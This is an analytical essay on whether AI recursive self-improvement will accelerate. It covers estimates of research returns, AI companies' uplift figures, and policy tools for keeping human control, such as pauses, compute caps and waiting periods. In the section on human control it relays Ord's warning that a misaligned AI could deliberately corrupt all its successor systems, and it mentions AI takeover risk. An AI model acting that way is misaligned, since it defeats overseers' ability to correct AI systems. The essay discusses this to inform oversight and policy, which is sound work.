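A software loop that runs on existing chips can avoid physical delays, so these delays are a better argument for steady progress in hardware, medicine or robotics than in algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* identifies another possible constraint that software cannot avoid. Developers may be unable to expand their methods of feedback and evaluation quickly enough without losing quality. A laboratory could shorten its tests, but would then risk building the next system on an improvement that did not work.

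### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert makes the fullest recent case for a nearly linear path in a March 2026 essay for Interconnects. He expects AI to become central to its own development and to bring large gains, but thinks friction will turn recursive self-improvement into what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He says a runaway loop would have to be closed, amplify itself, and keep running without losing efficiency.

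Lambert argues against the closed loop on the grounds that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a fixed test. But a model with a better score is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together across many measures. He recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing model designs, attracted great excitement during his doctoral studies but never changed his job.

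However, a loop can amplify improvement without being closed in Lambert's sense. In Burtsev's model, amplification depends on how much of each AI contribution reaches the next system, and people can remain in the process if they test and integrate the work efficiently. Chen and colleagues describe AI's lack of research taste as one of the main sceptical arguments, but point out that none of the sceptical results limits what AI could achieve under human direction.

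Models may also develop research taste. The newsletter issue *6/4* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took real research sessions where a person had made a mistake and asked its models for the next step. Its Mythos model chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected sessions with mistakes, the result does not show that the model has better judgement overall. Anthropic still rated its models below people at choosing which problems to pursue.

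Lambert argues against amplification on the grounds that each added agent contributes less. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share f of the work can be divided among N workers, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/N). With f at 90%, ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 agents just under ten times as fast.

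With f fixed, AI speeds up research once, and the path then keeps its former shape. But if better models raised f to 99%, 10,000 agents would work 99 times as fast. A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was structural or would diminish as models learned to divide up research, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. Another asked whether much of research might turn into tasks that are easy to check, which large numbers of agents could do with little friction.

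Human experience with large teams supports Lambert only in part. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. Their numbers did not make up for the difference in skill, which fits Lambert's doubts about the value of numbers. But the game also suggests that a more skilled AI researcher might achieve what a larger team of weaker ones could not.

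On the last premise, Lambert cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert also expects office politics to slow progress, because executives will keep deciding who gets scarce chips and are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone. He concedes that this friction is not substantial by itself. It would also weaken if the AI systems saved more computing power than they used, because companies would have a strong reason to give them more chips.

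Losses would keep improvement close to linear only if they rose when progress sped up and fell when it slowed. Suppose each unit of improvement would lead to another 1.5 units if nothing were lost. Losing 20% leaves 1.2 units, so the gains still grow, while losing 40% leaves 0.9, so they shrink toward zero. Lambert expects losses to rise as companies use more agents, which could hold back an acceleration, but he gives no reason for them to settle at the level that would make improvement linear.

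He comes closer to describing a correcting mechanism when he presents AI progress as a series of S-curves, each of which feels exponential at first and then levels off. Very large models brought one surge around GPT-4 in 2023, reasoning models brought another by 2025, and he expected better tools and workflows to bring a third in 2026. He doubts that AI will find the new approaches needed to start more curves.

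Suppose people discover a new approach every two years, and each is worth 20 points. If AI helps exhaust an approach in three months instead of two years, progress comes in steps, but the average remains 10 points a year. Any lead disappears while everyone waits for the next approach. This would keep capability close to a linear path without requiring an exact exponent, as long as new approaches of similar value kept arriving at a human pace. If AI began to find them too, the waits would shorten and progress would accelerate.

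## What do measurements show so far?

Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about three numbers: how much research it takes to improve algorithms, how much those algorithms improve AI, and how much the improved AI adds to research. The third is the hardest to measure. Most of the evidence on it comes from AI companies, which published far more about their own research in 2026 than before.

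### Estimates of the return to research

If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, a return to research (r) above 1 would make it accelerate. To estimate r, researchers need records of how much a field's software improved and how much work went into improving it.

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate the Elo gain from each innovation and count the tests they run on proposed changes. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho converted the Elo gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports the resulting estimate of r as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, the 95% range runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, with roughly a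 one-in-eight chance that r is above 1. Because each test uses computing power as well as a developer's idea, the figure is partly a return to experiments.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning, programs that solve logic problems, and programs that find the best plan within given limits. For these fields they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. With a single data point per field, they could not check whether the model fitted. Some of the measures also did not match the simple model of a self-improvement loop, which needs the cost of running an AI researcher. The figures for image recognition, for example, track the cost of training. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to chess.

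Eth and Davidson made a similar comparison of outputs and inputs in 2025. Their range for a loop with a fixed stock of chips was 0.5 to 2.

In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill of METR estimated r for language models in two ways, in work that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Counting published papers again gave a central estimate above 1, with a very wide range. The second method used OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model training became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort, based on how OpenAI divided its research budget. By that measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r comes to about 0.96.

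That estimate applies to a company that keeps adding chips. If the number of chips were fixed and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour were 1, extra AI labour would raise only the third of research effort that labour supplies, and the effective return would be about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction would bring all their estimates below 1.

| Evidence | Measure of effort | Estimate of r |
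|---|---|---|
| US economy | Effective number of researchers | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83, standard error 0.15 |
| Four other fields of software | People publishing papers | Medians above 1, not significant |
| Language models | Staff and chips at OpenAI | About 0.96 |
| Language models, chips fixed | Staff and chips at OpenAI | About 0.3 |
| Eth and Davidson's judgement, chips fixed | Growth in research effort | 0.5 to 2 |

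The estimates for software are well above those for the whole economy before any correction for a fixed stock of chips. With the correction, the estimate for language models is about as low as the economy's. Together, the estimates do not show whether the return is above or below 1.

### Weak data and better experiments

Ho and Whitfill doubt both the data and the model behind these estimates, including their own. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, today's language models rely on residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network as well as through it, and image recognition research inspired much of that design.

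Counting only OpenAI's spending leaves out university research. That research has probably grown more slowly than research at companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. If effort had actually grown 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold, r would be 1.2 instead of 0.96. But academic ideas may count for less, because nobody knows whether they will work in the largest training runs.

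The output data are no better. They are mostly average growth rates, so the estimates assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Some earlier estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent alone. Even if it is, an analyst who knows only the ratio can tell which side of the threshold a loop is on but not how quickly it will move away.

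They worry more about extrapolation, because economists built Jones's model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automation could take AI research far outside that range.

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now teach more than further statistics on old data. They suggest three kinds:

- Vary training data and algorithms separately, to find out how much of past progress came from better data.
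- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find.
- Take algorithms that work well in small training runs and test them in larger ones, to see how often the gains carry over.

The last of these is expensive, because a full test needs a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions for AI companies. A company could randomly vary how much AI labour its teams get, rather than the number of people on them. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would bear directly on whether computing power is a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and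 running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to test whether the three elasticities in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration already multiply to more than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips had all been growing roughly threefold a year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, their estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With these values, the product exceeds 1 only if the third elasticity, the response of research effort to capability, is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

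One more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes 15% more research effort if the return is 1. So the loop can sustain its own growth rate only if each new point raises research effort by that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

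To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that they get about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. With that figure, the product of the three elasticities is 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires.

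This result is sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency growth. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two estimates for the whole development process, of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. They do not repeat the calibration with either, but doing so with the 3.5-fold rate lowers the threshold from 15% to 13%. A tenfold rate, with research effort still tripling, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The reported gain of 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

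The index gives a rough check on the tenfold estimate. With an elasticity of 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year should add 15 index points without any extra chips. Training runs have also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which should add another 10 points, for a total of about 25. But Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points. A threefold gain in efficiency fits better, because it implies a total of about 17 points a year.

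If efficiency is growing tenfold, capability must respond to it less strongly than the calibration assumes. An elasticity of 4.2 would match a gain of 16 points a year, and the threshold would then be about 11%, above the reported 9%. This check is approximate because few reliable figures exist for training runs after 2024.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high as well. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared what they produced using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, recommending a larger sample and better framing. It also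 found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Even an accurate figure for personal output would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour supplies a third of research effort and chips are fixed, quadrupling everyone's output raises total effort by only about 59%, or 3% per index point. METR's own survey of technical workers in early 2026 found smaller gains in personal output, of 1.4 to 2 times.

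The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions. Each figure in the last two columns is the product of the three elasticities. Self-sustaining acceleration requires this product to be above 1.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples yearly | Product if it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
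| Fourfold for staff, who supply a third of effort | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only one combination passes the threshold, and it takes the highest estimate of both efficiency growth and uplift at face value.

Research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but at that rate it would soon become significant. If, for illustration, running agents accounted for an average of 5% of research spending, total effort would have grown at least 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The threshold would then be about 21% with threefold efficiency growth and 10% with tenfold growth.

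The strongest reason to think the loop may be closer to acceleration is that the 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight brought the total to four times. Each of the later points would then have added about 15%, almost exactly the threshold, even if efficiency only triples each year. Nobody has published the series of measurements that would show whether this happened.

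The calibration also leaves out feedback through revenue and through the cost of running AI. For example, better algorithms can let the same chips run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push total feedback above 1 even if the main loop falls short. The early plateau in METR's NanoGPT test suggests that this loop is weak at present.

### How much research does AI do?

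The apparent speed-up at Anthropic shrinks as the measure gets closer to research progress. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff estimated their own productivity gain at fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

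*Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, attributes the gap between the last two figures to diminishing returns. In Jones's equation, four times the effort yields less than twice the pace only if λ is below 0.5. But the shortage of chips could explain the gap even if no work is duplicated. If labour supplies a third of research effort and λ is 1, making staff four times as productive speeds up research by 59%, which fits Anthropic's description. The cause matters for forecasts because buying chips would remove the shortage but not the diminishing returns from duplicated work.

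Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. If that 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.35. AI does help with the rest, so the true figure could be higher. Still, a rapid rise in the share Claude leads can have a modest effect on the overall pace while people lead most of the work.

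AI does best when someone else has chosen the goal. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not carry over to real training runs. However, the test is the same for every model, so the results show how quickly this skill has improved.

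In a longer project, Anthropic had Claude agents work by themselves on how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing costs. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

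The models' judgement remains weaker. In Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, Mythos Preview usually improved on steps that researchers had got wrong. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, its models did better only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar contrast in benchmark results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

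OpenAI's data mostly concern how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. In a chart Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed near $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

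These figures measure inputs, and a company can spend four times as much on agents without learning four times as much. Some signs also point to greater output. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though its supply of chips had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of what they did.

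OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Has progress sped up?

AI progress, as measured by METR's time horizon, has clearly sped up. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This means the horizon grows by a factor of about eight each year, up from 3.3.

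It is less clear that the pace is still rising. Anthropic cites three of its own models:

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Doublings since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A year later | 1.5 hours | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A year after that | 12 hours | 3 |

By this comparison, growth was slower in the second year than in the first. Three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown, since any of them may have been ahead of or behind the industry's trend. But the results are at least as consistent with a one-time increase in pace as with continuous acceleration.

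The time horizon may not show whether progress stays steady or accelerates from here, because a test can't distinguish the two once models reach its ceiling. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the most it could measure without new tasks. Models have also reached near-perfect scores on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests fixing real software bugs, scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests reproducing published research, they rose from about 20% to near-perfect in 15 months.

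The ECI has more room to measure further gains, but it shows less sign of a recent acceleration. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier in June 2024. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than a year earlier. The models come from different companies and the two periods overlap, so the comparison is rough, but neither pair suggests that the index is now rising much faster than before.

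Public models may also lag behind what companies have. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. The company also saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was improving faster. This is evidence that one part of the self-improvement loop is getting stronger, but not yet that overall progress is speeding up.

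Faster progress may have causes other than the self-improvement loop. Companies have been adding chips and staff rapidly, and new training methods brought a jump in reasoning ability. In August 2025, before most of the recent automation, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave it 8%. The drop in the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold rise in the growth rate, but this is a different measure, and the number of chips was still growing.

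### From a local measurement to a path

The strength of feedback is the extra progress that comes from an extra unit of capability, and output alone is not enough to measure it. Suppose two companies both double their pace of improvement in a year. One tripled its chips, while the other adopted a better model and kept its chips and staff fixed. Only the second company's doubling is evidence of strong feedback. Telling the two causes apart at a real company would require giving comparable teams different models while keeping everything else equal.

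A large uplift does not show strong feedback either. At two companies where AI has quadrupled research effort, the next index point might add 15% at one and 2% at the other. The first would be at the calibration's threshold and the second far below it. The future path depends on how much the next improvement will contribute, which the fourfold increase so far does not measure.

The usual estimate of r becomes unreliable when self-improvement starts to matter. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, which gives the true return only if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. Suppose the true return is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. If AI then makes effort grow ninefold a year, efficiency responds gradually, so the measured return drops to 0.5 at once, then recovers to 0.75 after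 one year and 0.9 after two. An analyst would conclude from the drop that research had run into sharply diminishing returns, even though the true return was still 1.

Even a perfect measurement would apply only to today's AI. If each index point now adds 9% to research effort, and that gain rises by 0.3 percentage points with every further point, it will reach 15% after 20 points, which would take two years at ten points a year. If the gain instead falls from the same 9% by 0.3 percentage points each time, because the remaining tasks are harder to automate, it will drop to 3% over the same period.

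Cunningham and colleagues think estimating the loop's strength repeatedly is arguably the most important empirical task in this field. So far they have one rough average, covering the 16 points since February 2025, and they would need at least two estimates to show a trend.

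## What does each path mean for human control?

People keep control of AI partly by noticing when something has gone wrong and responding, for example by withdrawing a model, retraining it or passing a law. Responding takes time, and how much AI improves in the meantime depends on the path.

Suppose people always act six months after they notice a problem. The table shows how much capability rises during that delay under the power law dA/dt = kA^p, with capability A starting at 1 and k = 1 per year.

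| Path | Problem noticed at the start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear (p = −1) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Linear (p = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 0.65 | 4.8 | 35 |
| Faster than exponential (p = 1.2) | 0.69 | 19 | 96,875 |

The paths differ little at the start, so a procedure that works well in the first year may still fail later. On the linear path, people have to handle a gain of the same size each time, and it falls from 50% of existing capability at the start to 10% after four years. On the exponential path, the gain is always 65% of existing capability. With p = 1.2, people who notice a problem after four years will be acting on a system 32 times as capable as the one they studied.

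People would still be short of time if AI self-improvement levelled off. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI stopped improving today. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, the Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck in cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

A fast path can be dangerous whatever its shape. In his 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord warns that if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. He calls a constant-factor increase in pace a "linear speed-up", and a path of any shape can have one. If the linear path in the table ran ten times as fast, it would add 5 units during every six-month response. The exponential path takes about two years to reach that rate.

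Ord also lists dangers that depend less on speed. Larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. That risk depends more on the number of generations than on how long they take. If each generation had a 5% chance of passing on a flaw that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 generations would be 64%.

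### Why people may miss the change

A loop can start to amplify its own gains before anyone sees progress speed up. In Burtsev's model, amplification is very weak when the reproduction number is just above 1. With the same half-year delay and research speed as in the earlier example, a small lead would take 21 years to double at a reproduction number of 1.05, but about 16 months at 2. The danger therefore depends on how far the number rises, and benchmark results may look normal while it is rising.

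The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company can progress quickly by adding chips and staff. An alarm set to go off when progress reaches twice its old pace would go off for that company, but not for one whose loop had just crossed the threshold. An alarm tied to a level of capability could also fail, because in Burtsev's middle scenario the loop stops amplifying its gains well before AI reaches the level he labels AGI.

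Burtsev recommends checking whether each gain in AI's research ability produces more further progress than the last. This would be a better warning sign than the speed of progress, but companies have not yet published the repeated measurements it requires.

### What different limits would change

Ord mentions possible restrictions such as limits on monthly capability gains and enforced pauses at set levels. Others have proposed limits on computing power or on which models may do AI research. We can compare these restrictions by applying each to the same loop, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips, which gives p = 1.1. Capability again starts at 1, with k = 1 per year.

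| Rule | Capability after 4 years | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 165 | passes every finite level by the end of year 10 |
| Six-month pause after every tenfold gain | 74 | up to 100-fold a year |
| Percentage growth rate held at its starting level | 55 | exponential |
| Half as many chips | 21 | passes every finite level soon after year 15 |
| Only today's models may do research | 9 | superlinear, with a falling percentage rate |
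| Yearly gain held at its starting level | 5 | linear |

Halving the number of chips greatly slows this loop in the first four years, but p stays at 1.1, so growth still accelerates. The pauses have a smaller effect at first but rule out singular growth. Letting only today's models do research lowers p to 0.5, because better models no longer add research labour. A company could still speed up research by buying chips and running more copies of the permitted models.

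A limit on computing power works best when the software loop is weak. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of time horizons, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. But its model assumes that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Eth and Davidson warn in a 2025 paper for Forethought that rapid software progress would quickly make rules based on computing power out of date. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a training run just under a fixed legal threshold would achieve as much as a run nine times larger does today. If efficiency doubled every month, then after one year it would match a run about 4,000 times larger.

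*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limiting how much of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, but they want to use it to set up a more lasting policy.

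In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that caps on AI R&D compute are about as good as limits on the models used for research, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately while a limit on models has more effect in the long run.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause is hard to time because nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable. Pausing too early uses up the extra time when safety work can achieve less, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The paper recommends adjustable brakes, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that varies. A pause in adding hardware might also do less than its supporters expect. Eth and Davidson estimate that software could keep AI improving at about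 today's rate for another year or so, even if self-improvement then died out.

The other limits depend on reporting rules, which don't slow anything down themselves. Ord wants to know how long each generation takes, while Eth and Davidson want companies to measure software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check how companies divide their computing power. Each figure measures something different, and a regulator would need all of them to tell whether progress sped up because of a faster self-improvement loop or a bigger budget.

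### Human review and waiting periods

Human review can set a minimum length for each round of improvement. Suppose building the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without review, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If people always spend three months reviewing a system before it can help build the next one, every round will take at least three months.

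| Round | Months to build | Months including review | Total months so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 47.9 |

No round can take less than three months, so there can be at most four a year. By Ord's theorem, this rules out singular growth but still allows fast exponential growth. If each round improved capability by 50%, capability would be 130 times its starting level after five years and would then grow about fivefold a year.

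The protection depends on the review staying at three months. Review takes up a fifth of the first round but 97% of the eighth, so the company would have a growing incentive to shorten it. If review times also halved with every round, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. Reviewers would also need to judge each system within three months, however capable it had become.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which recommends laws that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

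A waiting period makes each round of self-improvement longer without changing its strength. Amodei compares it to a control rod, but the rod in Fermi's pile reduced the number of new fissions each fission caused. The waiting period is closer to the delayed neutrons, which slowed the reaction without stopping it.

The delay may also be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In the review example above, nobody starts the next round until the review is over.

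Using the same group's modelling, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major releases, a company might avoid much of the delay by updating its models in small steps.

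### Could a rule allow only linear improvement?

A regulator could try to restrict only processes that improve faster than linearly. This rule would target runaway feedback and leave ordinary software alone, but it would have to specify a measure of improvement, a period and a method of detection, each of which raises problems.

Recent progress would already break the rule if measured by algorithmic efficiency, since a threefold gain every year is exponential, but it might comply if measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A company that gained exactly one ECI point a month would be on a linear path, even if it had to multiply its effective computing power every year to keep that pace. If "linear" meant proportional returns instead, the rule would allow exponential growth at any speed.

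A slow acceleration takes years to detect. Suppose a system gains 10 points in the first half-year, and each later half-year's gain is 10% larger than the one before. If measurements of each gain are typically off by two points, a simple trend test would need about three years of data to show convincingly that the gains were growing. If each gain were 50% larger than the last, 18 months would be enough. But by then the system would have gained 47.5 points, and it would gain about another 34 if the response took six months.

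Even a clear acceleration might come from extra chips instead of the loop. Companies could also get around the rule by replacing their training process every year. If the successive processes improved a company's models by 10, 20 and 40 points a year, its progress would accelerate even though each process was linear.

The rule would also not guard against the danger Ord describes. A linear path that became ten times as steep would still be linear, so the rule would allow the new pace once the change was over. Capping the total gain in any six months, unless an outside review approves more, would address the response-time problem directly. Regulators would still need an agreed measure, but they would not have to work out the shape of the path.

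### What companies and governments did in 2026

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for preparations for a slowdown. The company said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several companies in several countries to accept the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in the lead.

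In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes US rules in response.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November essay also described actions by Anthropic. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

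Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff. He estimates that the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate, since the waits would total only 12 weeks over the six further generations he assumes for illustration.

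Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to support but hard to turn into law.

Some members of the US Congress want much stricter rules. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. That month, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

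The first of these bills would cap AI capability, and the second would try to stop the self-improvement loop. Both depend heavily on definitions. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on chips and to write code that filters data. A ban on all "self-improving AI" could cover this routine work. A ban on only fully autonomous self-improvement would allow a fast loop in which people still made a few decisions.

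The White House has taken milder steps. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and that the White House has moved towards an incident hotline with China. These measures could help people respond to problems sooner, but neither directly limits the self-improvement loop.

### The case against restriction

Delaying AI would do harm if its benefits are as large as its developers expect. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How much harm a restriction would do depends on its design. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on improving capabilities from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. More people could then use today's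 models, but better ones would take longer to arrive.

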